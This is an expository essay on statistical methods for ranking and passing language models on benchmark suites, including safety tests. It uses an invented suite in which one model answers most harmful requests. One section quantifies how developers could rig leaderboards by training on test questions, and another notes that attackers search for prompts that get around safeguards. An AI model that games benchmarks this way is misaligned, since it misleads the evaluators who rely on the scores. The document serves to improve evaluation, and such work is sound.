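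Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on all 57 subjects. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. The result depended on how similar the measures were. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in 81 per cent of cases. On OpenML, another collection, only four of 80 data sets met any of the three conditions, although 40 gave a consistent ranking anyway. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other. If no model does, they recommend shortlisting the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it.

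Ranking models by pairwise majority does not make safety failures easier to see, even when the majorities are consistent. In the invented suite, A beats each of the other models by nine tests to one, so it ranks first. Adding seven safer competitors was enough to put B ahead under average ranks, but no number of them would move A from first place under pairwise majority, because A would still beat each one on nine tests.

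### Training on the tests

A developer can also improve a model's position by training it on the benchmark questions, so that it learns the answers without becoming more capable. Average ranks are clearly harder to change this way. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. They assumed that training produces a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. The calculation covered 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, and 22 models on MMLU. The table gives the median number of tasks across models.

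| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Median score | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Mean score | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |

Mean win rate is much harder to manipulate than the mean score because a perfect result on a task counts only as a first place, however far it exceeds the leader's score. Suppose that a model in the middle of a large field has a win rate of about 0.5 on every task, and the leader's mean win rate is 0.95. Learning the answers to a task raises the model's win rate there by 0.5, so it must do this on 90 per cent of the tasks to close the gap of 0.45. If the same two models have mean scores of 50 and 70 per cent, a perfect score adds 50 points on a typical task, so learning the answers to 40 per cent of the tasks is enough.

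The medians describe models in the middle of the ranking, but a developer whose model is already close to the top has more reason to cheat. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would move 14 per cent of models to first place under the mean score and 5 per cent under mean win rate, though with only 22 models these figures are very uncertain. On BIG-Bench Hard the figures are 0.98 and 0.49 per cent, and pairwise majority is slightly harder to manipulate, at 0.33 per cent. Real cheating would be less effective than Gordienko and colleagues assume, because training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

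They also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in the worst case. This offers little practical protection, since they solved the problem exactly for both suites.

Their calculations keep the list of competitors fixed, so they do not cover cheating by adding near-copies of a model. Adding near-copies may be easier than training on 22 of 24 tasks. The 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, and many were close variants of each other.

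### The link between cheating and hidden failures

Mean win rate counts whether one model beats another on a task, not by how much. This limits what a model can gain from training on the tests, but it also hides single failures, because a disastrous score counts no more than a narrow last place. Gordienko and colleagues studied only the effect on cheating.

The mean score also gives each task a formal weight of one divided by the number of tasks. But competing models often have very similar mean scores, so one extreme result can outweigh all the other differences between them. On the leaderboard for long documents, only 0.011 separates second place from fifth. Llama 4 Maverick could have moved from fifth to second by raising its score on one task by 0.06. Because one result can change the mean this easily, a single bad result also shows in it.

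A ranking method that hides single failures can still be vulnerable to cheating. Pairwise majority and the median score both ignore a single disastrous result, but under either method a typical model can cheat successfully by training on about half the tasks or fewer.

The limit also affects honest developers. If A's refusal rate rose from 20 to 96 per cent, A would still be last on the safety test, so its average rank would stay the same whether the developer had made the model safer or trained it to recognise the test questions. Its average score would rise by 7.6 points in either case. A rule that rejects a model for failing one safety test makes that test the most valuable one to cheat on, since training on it alone could hide the failure. Evaluators who use such a rule therefore have a strong reason to keep the questions secret.

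## What does a significance test on ranks say about safety?

In the invented suite, the Friedman test was highly significant, and the model with the best average rank answered 80 per cent of harmful requests. The test's null hypothesis is that all the models have the same expected rank on tasks like those in the suite. Rejecting it supports only the conclusion that some of the models tend to rank differently on such tasks. It does not show which models differ, and it gives no information about any single task or the size of any gap in scores.

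Sometimes a researcher can conclude only that the systems differ, not which ones, as when Demšar compared every pair of C4.5 versions at the 5 per cent level. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) compared seven systems that explain a model's predictions in words. On a measure of causal language, the Friedman test gave a p-value below 0.001, but the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any of the 21 pairs.

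### The benchmarks as a sample

The Friedman test treats each benchmark as an independent draw from a larger population of tasks, so its sample size is the number of benchmarks. But researchers rarely choose benchmarks at random. Demšar simulated researchers who want to show the advantages of a particular algorithm and so tend to pick data sets that suit it. He could make the same algorithms look more or less different by changing the strength of this bias.

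People who build a safety suite also choose its tasks deliberately. They may include chemical weapons and cyberattacks because those harms worry them most. That is sensible, but it makes it unclear what population of tasks the p-value describes. They also care about these particular tasks, so if a model helps people make chemical weapons, its probable rank on other hazards does little to reassure them.

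Overlapping tests can also exaggerate the evidence that models differ. If the nine capability tests in the invented suite all measure one ability, they are closer to one observation than to nine. With a single capability test and the safety test, the average ranks would be 2.5 for A, 1.5 for B, 2.5 for C and 3.5 for D. The Friedman statistic would fall from 23.52 to 2.4, which is far from significant, because almost all the evidence for a difference came from counting the same ability nine times.

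### Large gaps that go undetected

With few benchmarks, rank tests miss even large and consistent differences. Cedro and Martens compared seven systems on six data sets, so the critical difference was about 3.68 places on a scale from 1 to 7. A system that came second on all six data sets would not have differed significantly from one that came fifth on all six. Reducing the critical difference to one place would have taken 82 data sets.

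A test on ranks can miss a large safety difference even when it compares only two models. Suppose model B is safer than model A on all five safety tests in a suite. An exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, because a fair coin has a 1 in 16 chance of landing the same way five times in a row. The difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level, even if A answers 80 per cent of harmful requests on every test and B answers 1 per cent. Comparing the answers to individual prompts would show the difference, since chance cannot plausibly explain 80 harmful answers out of 100 against one out of 100.

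Two models can differ in safety even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two rules for deciding whether to replace a model with an updated version. The first releases the update unless a test detects harm. The second releases it only if a test shows that any loss is within a fixed tolerance. In their example, the update's true score is 0.20 lower than the old model's, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error of the evaluation is 0.10. The first rule releases this update 56 per cent of the time and the second 0.08 per cent. If the standard error were twice as large, the first rule would release it 81 per cent of the time, so a less precise evaluation makes a harmful update more likely to pass.

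Checking more tasks can make the first rule, which is based on detecting harm, even weaker. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lost slightly more than the tolerance on one of 32 tasks, with 512 examples per task. With the usual correction for multiple tests, the first rule released the update in 99.7 per cent of trials, compared with 2.6 per cent for the other rule. This update would have done little damage, because its loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002. But the correction would weaken protection against larger losses too, because it reduces the risk of blocking a safe model by requiring stronger evidence of harm before blocking any model.

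### Testing that a model is not much worse

The second rule is a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) defines the null hypothesis as the new model being unacceptably worse than a reference model, and the evaluator needs enough evidence to reject it. The evaluator must decide how much worse is unacceptable, called the margin, before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose a margin that the model happens to meet.

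To apply the test to a safety task, the evaluator runs both models on the same prompts and subtracts the old model's refusal rate from the new model's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference. If the margin is two percentage points, the new model passes when the whole interval lies above −2. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5 per cent level.

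Medical researchers use these tests when a new treatment is gentler or cheaper and only has to be about as good as the old one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers set a margin of eight percentage points and found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so they accepted the new treatment as non-inferior.

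*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) uses the method to test whether a language model stays accurate when another model challenges its answers. The researchers fixed a margin of five percentage points before the relevant runs. The model they trained to cope with disagreement passed, with an interval of −1.5 to +6.1 points for the change in accuracy. The base model clearly failed, with an interval of −28.8 to −13.5 points.

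A model can also fail because the evaluation was too small. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested AI agents against a margin of 0.10 in average reward, and four of six variants failed only because their intervals were too wide. The study had 15 tasks, and one run raised the average reward by 0.133 while another run of the same configuration lowered it by the same amount. Failing because of wide intervals is not evidence of harm, but if the tasks had measured safety, the evaluator would still have had no grounds for calling those variants safe enough.

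Passing does not guarantee safety either, because the margin may be too wide. In one version of the invented suite, A refused 98.0 per cent of harmful requests and B refused 99.9 per cent. With 1,000 requests, the interval for the difference would be about −2.8 to −1.0 percentage points. A would pass with a three-point margin, although it fails to refuse 20 times as often as B. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) uses a three-point margin, in both directions, to check whether a way of speeding up language models changes their safety and capability results. Of its 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The other two failed because of a quirk in the calculation, even though their observed difference was exactly zero. A three-point margin may be reasonable for many tasks, but it is far too wide for requests about chemical weapons that a good model almost never answers.

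The choice of reference model also matters. If the reference refuses only 24 per cent of harmful requests, a model that refuses 20 per cent can pass with a five-point margin. And if a developer compares each new version with the previous one, ten versions that each lose one point could all pass with a two-point margin while the refusal rate falls by ten points. Testing against a fixed maximum failure rate avoids both problems. The null hypothesis is then that the model's failure rate is above that maximum.

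### Passing every task

Suppose a suite has ten safety tasks and an evaluator wants to show that a model is acceptable on all of them. The evaluator can test each task at the 5 per cent level without a correction like those in Demšar's procedure, because the model is approved only if it passes all ten tests. If the model is in fact unacceptable on the cyberattack task, it will pass that test by luck at most 5 per cent of the time, and requiring it to pass nine other tests cannot make a mistaken approval more likely.

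Statisticians call this the intersection–union principle. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), citing work from 1982, explains that the researcher has only one chance to wrongly reject the combined null hypothesis, whereas each post-hoc comparison adds another. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not require the tasks to be independent, so overlap between tasks does not invalidate its conclusion, though it can invalidate the Friedman test's.

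Other claims do need a correction. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) points out that an evaluator who wants error bounds that hold for every task at once must divide the error level among the tasks. Testing many candidate models also makes a mistake more likely. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the 5 per cent level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0 per cent. A developer who keeps adjusting a failed model and retesting it on the same prompts has a similar problem, and needs new prompts or a plan made in advance for repeated testing.

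When a model must pass every task, good models fail more often as tasks are added. An acceptable model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35 per cent chance of passing them all. Using more prompts per task helps, and Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number. For an 80 per cent chance of approving a model exactly as good as the reference, with a two-point margin, the formula gives about 45,000 prompts for one task and about 69,000 per task for ten. It is very cautious because it assumes almost nothing about how the scores vary, and tests designed for yes-or-no outcomes can need far fewer prompts.

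The 5 per cent limit applies to the chance that a flawed model passes, which is also easy to confuse with the chance that an approved model is unsafe. If a developer tests 1,000 flawed versions and ten good ones, each at the 5 per cent level, up to 50 flawed versions could pass, outnumbering the good ones. Pollanen (*The Price of Correlated Tests*, 2026) calculates what it would take for 99 per cent of the approved models from such a pool to be good. He assumes that a model must pass every test, and that each test passes a flawed model 30 per cent of the time and fails a good one 5 per cent of the time.

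| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66 |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10 |

If one test misses a flaw, similar tests will probably miss it too, so repeating them adds little evidence. But each repetition gives a good model another chance to fail. These results are calculations from a simple mathematical model, not measurements. When several imperfect tests check one requirement, Pollanen considers letting a model fail a few of them. He does not extend this to separate mandatory requirements, so a model that must refuse to help with both cyberattacks and chemical weapons would have to meet each requirement.

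### No failures in 1,000 prompts

When the question is whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed mark, the best possible test result is no failures at all. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing this result is

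p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero, provided they have more than 30 cases.

With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 failures, and someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 prompts raises the upper limit to about 0.47 per cent.

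The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every failure and that each prompt is an independent case, so 100 prompts asked ten times each can't be counted as 1,000 cases. Repetition is still useful, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5 per cent in a small open model, even at a setting meant to make its answers as predictable as possible.

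More importantly, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English. The rule puts the upper limit at 4 per cent. But the model gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3 per cent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, so the English result was a poor guide to what someone could get by translating a request.

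Attackers make this problem worse because they search for prompts that work. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets around a model's safeguards. A random test of 1,000 phrasings would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on how often ordinary users would see a failure, if the test prompts resemble theirs, but it doesn't bound what a determined attacker would achieve. Assessing that requires testers who search for weaknesses as attackers do.

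### How certain is a rank?

Evaluators who still want to publish ranks can at least show how uncertain those ranks are. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model on each task by comparing every pair of models on the individual questions and applying Holm's correction. If two of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its plausible ranks run from 3 to 10. Here the sample size is the number of questions, so even a single benchmark can provide strong evidence about how models rank on it.

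Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In high school macroeconomics, the models formed distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the intervals overlapped almost completely, and they call the models "statistically interchangeable" because the available questions could not separate them.

If the safety test in the invented suite had 100 requests, the rank interval for B, C and D would be 1 to 3, because their refusal rates of 99, 98 and 97 per cent are too close to separate. A's rank would certainly be 4. These intervals are more informative than an average over ten tests because they isolate the safety result and show that A's last place is not due to chance. But they do not show how far behind A is, so Neuhof and Benjamini recommend publishing the scores as well.

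They also combine the intervals from all the tasks to predict a model's rank on a new one. In their MMLU example, the settings they chose guarantee only a 45 per cent chance that the prediction covers the true rank. The guarantee also requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it would not cover a test of dangerous requests added to a set of school and university subjects.

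Adding tasks is the obvious way to make a ranking more certain, but it does not always work. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. The researchers measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation relevant to a ranking that reflects lasting differences. For rankings of models on one benchmark, it is

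M/(M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts)),

where M is the variance between models, T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, S is the variance from models working better with some scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ts) but leaves S/s unchanged.

On the nine benchmarks of one leaderboard, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

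Spreading the tasks out helps people who want to know which model is generally the better agent. It does not help someone who needs to know whether a particular agent will delete files without permission, because fewer tasks test for that. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore rank agents consistently even when none of their scores is reliable enough to compare with a pass mark.

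## Which summaries expose a severe failure, and what do they cost?

Some summaries of a score matrix react more strongly to a bad result than average ranks do. The table shows which of the four invented models comes first under each summary in three cases. In all three, A is slightly ahead on all nine capability tests and last on the safety test. In the large failure, A refuses 20 per cent of harmful requests and B refuses 99 per cent. In the small failure, A refuses 98.0 per cent and B 99.9 per cent. In the shared failure, A refuses 20 per cent and B 24 per cent, and C and D are no better.

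| Summary | Large failure | Small failure | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | A | A | A |
| Average score | B | A | A |
| Mean of standardised scores | A | A | A |
| Weakest-link score (a model's lowest score) | B | A | B |
| Halfway between average score and weakest link | B | A | B |
| CVaR (average harm over the worst 5% of safety prompts) | B | B | All equal |
| At most 5% failures, then average rank | B | A | None passes |
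| At most 0.5% failures, then average rank | None passes | B | None passes |

### Standardised scores

The second ranking in Landsgesell and colleagues' *ScoringBench* averages standardised scores, which give a model's distance from the average model in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the models' scores spread). This removes the units, so Elo points and minutes can go into the same average.

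On each capability test, A's standardised score is 1.34 and B's is 0.45. In the large failure, the four refusal rates average 78.5 with a standard deviation of 33.8, so A's standardised score on the safety test is −1.73 and B's is 0.61. Over all ten tests, A averages 1.03 and B 0.46, so A comes first.

A's failure has so little effect on its average because it also increases the standard deviation. Among k models, no standardised score can be lower than −√(k − 1), which is −1.73 for four models, and A is almost at that minimum. When the failure is small, A still gets −1.72 on the safety test, and its average is again 1.03. With so few models, standardising works almost like ranking. With 30 models the minimum is −5.4, so an isolated failure stands out more. But if several models fail, their scores increase the standard deviation again.

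Standardising also treats one standard deviation as equally important on every benchmark. If all the models refused between 99.96 and 99.99 per cent of requests, standardising would give those tiny differences as much weight as the differences on any other benchmark.

Landsgesell and colleagues recommend publishing a summary based on ranks beside one that reflects the size of differences. This is good general advice, but both summaries rank A first in the invented suite, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a suite contains no severe failure.

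### The weakest link

A model's weakest-link score is its lowest score on any benchmark in the suite. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety-critical evaluations should use this score by default. In their example, a model scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The model looks competent if judged by its average of 0.79, but its weakest-link score is 0.41.

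They argue that some qualities depend on others. Coherence cannot make up for a false answer, and helpfulness cannot make up for an unsafe one, such as a suggestion for committing a crime. They call such dependencies serial and compare them to a chain of reasoning, whose conclusion is no more reliable than its least reliable premise.

The weakest-link score exposes the large failure, because A's lowest score is 20 and B's is 80. It also has an advantage over ranks when every model fails. In the shared failure, B ranks first, but its score of 24 is low enough to alert any reader, and adding competitors would not change that score.

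Ranking models by their lowest score misses the small failure. A's lowest score is the 81 it gets on each capability test, and B's is 80, so A comes first. A's refusal rate of 98.0 per cent is its highest score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This method compares refusal rates directly with quiz results, but answering 2 in 100 dangerous requests may be unacceptable even though getting 19 in 100 quiz questions wrong may hardly matter.

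### HELM Lite and its translation test

Gilda and Gilda compared the two summaries on HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM with ten tests. Among 54 models, none of the top five by average score was in the top five by weakest-link score, and one model moved 21 places. The full rankings were still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order. On HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five tests, four models were in both top fives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth by average but twelfth by weakest link because it scored only 0.28 on a test of hard mathematics.

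The HELM Lite result depends heavily on one test, translation, so it is weaker evidence that averages hide failures than it looks. HELM Lite scores translations with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference. Even good translations get low BLEU scores, because a sentence usually has many correct translations. In May 2025, the best score of any model was 26.2 on translation and between 50.2 and 97.2 on the other nine tests, according to *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025).

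No model on that leaderboard could have had a weakest-link score above 26.2, even with perfect results on every other test. If a model scored above 26.2 on the other nine tests, its weakest-link score was its BLEU score. Gilda and Gilda name translation, at 0.26, as the weakest link in HELM Lite, so the top of their second ranking probably reflects little more than how well models translate.

Palmyra X V3, a model from 2023, had the best BLEU score. Under weakest-link ranking, which compares models by their lowest scores, no other model could have outranked it unless one of Palmyra's other nine scores was lower than its BLEU score. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had already found it best at translation when they launched the suite in *HELM Lite*, but they warned readers not to make much of that result because it relied on BLEU. They also called averaging such different measures "dubious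 semantically", so they used mean win rate instead.

Taking the minimum brings back, in a more severe form, the problem that average ranks are meant to avoid, which is that scores on different tests may not be comparable. Suppose someone adds 60 points to every model's BLEU score. Every average rises by 6 points and the order by average stays the same, but translation is no longer the lowest score, and the order by minimum may change completely. Averaging requires a given difference in scores to mean the same thing on every test, while taking the minimum requires a given score to mean the same thing, so that 26 in translation is really worse than 50 in question answering.

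Even the minimum score can hide a safety failure if the suite includes a test on which every model scores very low. Suppose that model A refuses 30 per cent of harmful requests, and the suite gains a translation test on which the four models score 26, 25, 24 and 23. These become their minimum scores, and A ranks first again although it answers 70 per cent of harmful requests.

HELM Lite has no safety tests, so the comparison cannot show that averages hide safety failures in particular. Its tests also aren't serial in Gilda and Gilda's sense, because a bad translation doesn't make a correct answer in mathematics wrong. Gilda and Gilda do not recommend the minimum for qualities that fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish. Their argument is much better suited to a suite in which one test measures whether the model is safe to use at all.

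### A low minimum can be bad luck

A weakest-link score also tends to be lower than the model's true worst performance, because chance lowers some test scores and the minimum is usually one of them. If a model's long-run accuracy is 80 per cent on each of ten tests, and each test has 100 questions, its lowest score will average about 74 per cent. With 1,000 questions per test, it will average about 78 per cent.

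*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, never too low and usually too high. The same bias arises when researchers try several prompts and keep a language model's best score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that this raises the score even for a model that is guessing.

The bias can change the order of models because it is not the same for all of them. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that it is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal, so the minimum most understates models that perform evenly. A rival whose true accuracy is 90 per cent on nine tests and 75 per cent on the tenth will have a minimum that averages about 75, because the nine better scores almost never fall that low. On average, the rival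 would beat the even model's minimum of 74, although the rival's true worst performance is five points lower.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found a related distortion in fairness measures. Several of these measures compare a model's best and worst results across groups of people. Noise exaggerates the gap, especially when some groups are small. Resampling the data many times, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, doesn't correct this because it adds more noise.

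One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the overall average. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) tested it on simulated clinical trials. The raw estimates identified the subgroup with the worst treatment effect 51 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 67 per cent for the shrunken estimates. Shrinkage makes sense if the groups are likely to resemble each other. It would be a poor choice for the invented suite, because it would pull A's refusal rate towards A's capability scores and make a real failure look milder.

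A's score of 20 per cent is 61 points below its other scores, a gap too large for noise to explain. Noise matters when evaluators use the minimum score to distinguish between models whose worst results are close together.

### A dial from minimum to maximum

Gilda and Gilda expect critics to object that the minimum is too conservative, because it would judge a model that excels on nine tests by its result on the tenth. They reply that the minimum is only one end of a range, and that evaluators should choose a point in the range and state their choice. For safety-critical uses, they defend the minimum as the default, arguing that overestimating an evaluation's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

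The range consists of ordered weighted averages, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. Evaluators sort a model's n scores from best to worst, call them s₁ to sₙ, and give a weight to each position:

OWA = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The weights add up to 1 and belong to positions in the sorted list, so the last weight applies to whichever test a model did worst on. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, putting it all on the first gives the maximum, and equal weights give the ordinary average. Gilda and Gilda describe the choice with a pessimism parameter,

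ρ = [0 × w₁ + 1 × w₂ + … + (n − 1) × wₙ]/(n − 1),

which is 0 for the maximum, 0.5 for the average and 1 for the minimum.

Evaluators have to publish the weights themselves as well as ρ, because very different weights can share the same ρ. The average and the median both have a ρ of 0.5, but in the large failure the average puts B first by 81.9 to 74.9, while the median puts A first by 81 to 80.

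Giving more weight to the lowest scores exposes some failures that the average misses. In the shared-failure example, B overtakes A once the worst score gets more than a fifth of the weight. But this doesn't expose the small failure, however much weight the lowest scores get. B's best score is higher than A's, 99.9 against 98.0, but when each model's scores are sorted, every other B score is one point below the A score in the same position. B therefore comes first only if each model's best score gets more than about 34 per cent of the weight, and a cautious summary would not weight the best score that heavily.

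Gilda and Gilda's reply answers the charge of excessive caution. It does not solve the problem of scales, because evaluators still have to sort results from different tests into a single list, and a BLEU score will still end up near the bottom.

### The worst prompts instead of the worst test

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases. To apply it to a language model, evaluators give each response a harm score and average the worst 5 per cent. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, write it as

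CVaR₀.₉₅ = E[L | L ≥ VaR₀.₉₅],

where L is the harm score for a prompt, E means the expected value and VaR₀.₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the harm scores. They use 901 prompts, so the worst 5 per cent is about 45 of them. Since all the prompts have harm scores on the same scale, CVaR avoids the comparison between refusals and quiz answers that defeats the minimum.

In the simplest case, a response scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The average over the worst 5 per cent of prompts is then the failure rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. In the small failure this gives 0.40 for A and 0.02 for B, so the twentyfold difference is plain. In the shared failure all four models get 1, as would a model that failed on exactly 5 per cent of prompts. (The formula needs care with scores like these. B's 95th percentile is 0, so every prompt is at or above it, and the formula averages over all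 of them. Averaging the worst 5 per cent directly avoids this.)

CVaR is useful when some failures are worse than others, but with yes-or-no outcomes it adds no information beyond the failure rate. Suppose one model gives mildly harmful answers (scored 0.1) to 10 per cent of prompts, and another gives extremely harmful answers (scored 1) to 1 per cent. Both have an average harm of 0.01, but the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of prompts is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

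CVaR can still hide a very rare severe failure. If one answer in 1,000 has a harm score of 1 and the rest are harmless, the CVaR is 0.02, a fifth of the figure for the mildly harmful model. Evaluators could look at the worst 0.1 per cent instead, but that would be a single answer in a test of this size, so the result would depend largely on luck.

CVaR also requires severity grades. Abhishek and colleagues use three language models as judges, and say the scores are suitable for comparing models but do not estimate real-world harm.

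Evaluators can also score a model by the worst of several answers to the same prompt. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), each model answered 60 medical cases ten times. The researchers' measure, Worst@k, takes the lowest of k scores drawn from the ten for each case and averages it over the cases. If repeated attempts are independent, taking the worst of ten would lower A's result on the safety test in the small failure from 98.0 to 81.7, and B's from 99.9 to 99.0. B would then lead the suite average by 81.9 to 81.1. This method requires collecting and grading ten times as many answers, and safety still has only a tenth of the weight in the average.

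### A pass mark on every task

A pass mark on a safety test is clearer as a maximum failure rate than as a minimum score. With a maximum of 0.5 per cent, A is rejected in the small-failure case because it fails on 2 per cent of requests, while B, C and D pass with failure rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent.

Which models pass depends on the maximum share of harmful requests they are allowed to answer. The same maximum rejects all four models in the large failure, because even B answers 1 per cent of harmful requests there. Raising it to 5 per cent would allow B, C and D to pass, but in the small failure A would also pass and would then rank first.

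Pass marks can also give the weakest-link score the common scale it lacks. Evaluators divide each failure rate by the maximum allowed on that task and take the largest ratio. A model fails if that ratio is above 1. Suppose the maximum is 30 per cent errors on a capability test and 0.5 per cent on the safety test. In the small failure, A's largest ratio is 2.0/0.5 = 4, from the safety test, so A fails. B's largest ratio is 20/30 = 0.67, from the capability tests, which are now its weakest link. Its safety failure rate is well within the limit.

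Medical schools have long argued about whether candidates should pass every part of an examination. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* distinguishes compensatory scoring, in which a good result on one part offsets a poor one on another, from conjunctive scoring, in which candidates must pass each part. Teachers in health care often strongly favor conjunctive scoring, but compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable because a total over many parts depends less on luck than each part does.

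Requiring candidates to pass every part of a test can fail most of them. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons took a test with eight stations, such as removing an appendix or closing an ileostomy. Nine passed on their total score, and nine passed when they also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one passed all eight. Two stations had pass rates of 31 per cent, so at most four trainees could have passed everything. The pass rates don't show whether the others lacked essential skills or whether the stations were too hard or too unreliable.

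A suite of AI benchmarks would have the same problem if every test had a pass mark. The obvious compromise is to set pass marks only for tasks where failure would be unacceptable, and to let good and bad results offset each other on the rest. For example, a model that will never be used for translation need not be rejected for translating only moderately well.

Examiners commonly calculate how reliable their scores are, but *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* observes that they hardly ever calculate how reliable the pass/fail decision is, which matters more to the candidate. For a safety test, this calculation shows how many prompts are needed. Suppose evaluators pass a model only if the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, B's single failure gives a limit of 0.47 per cent, so it passes.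 C's two failures give 0.63 per cent, so it does not pass, although its true failure rate of 0.2 per cent is well below 0.5 per cent. With 5,000 prompts and the same failure rates, B, C and D would all pass.

### Where should the mark be?

*Overcome the 60% passing score and improve the quality of assessment* objects to fixed pass marks like 60 per cent because tests differ in difficulty. The same mark lets weaker candidates pass if their version of the exam is easier. AI safety tests have the same problem, since a model may refuse 99.9 per cent of crude requests but far fewer of those disguised by a skilled attacker.

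A pass mark set relative to the other candidates, such as two standard deviations below their average, doesn't help if the whole group changes. None of the four invented models could fail that mark, even if one refused nothing, because no standardised score among four models can be lower than −1.73.

The same article recommends an absolute pass mark based on the judgement of a panel of experts. In the modified Angoff method, a common procedure, each expert estimates how a barely competent candidate would do, and the panel then discusses the estimates. *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* reports that pass marks set this way substantially reduced the failure rate in a clinical examination, with no sign that the decisions had become less sound. This suggests that many candidates had been failing because of where the pass mark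 was set.

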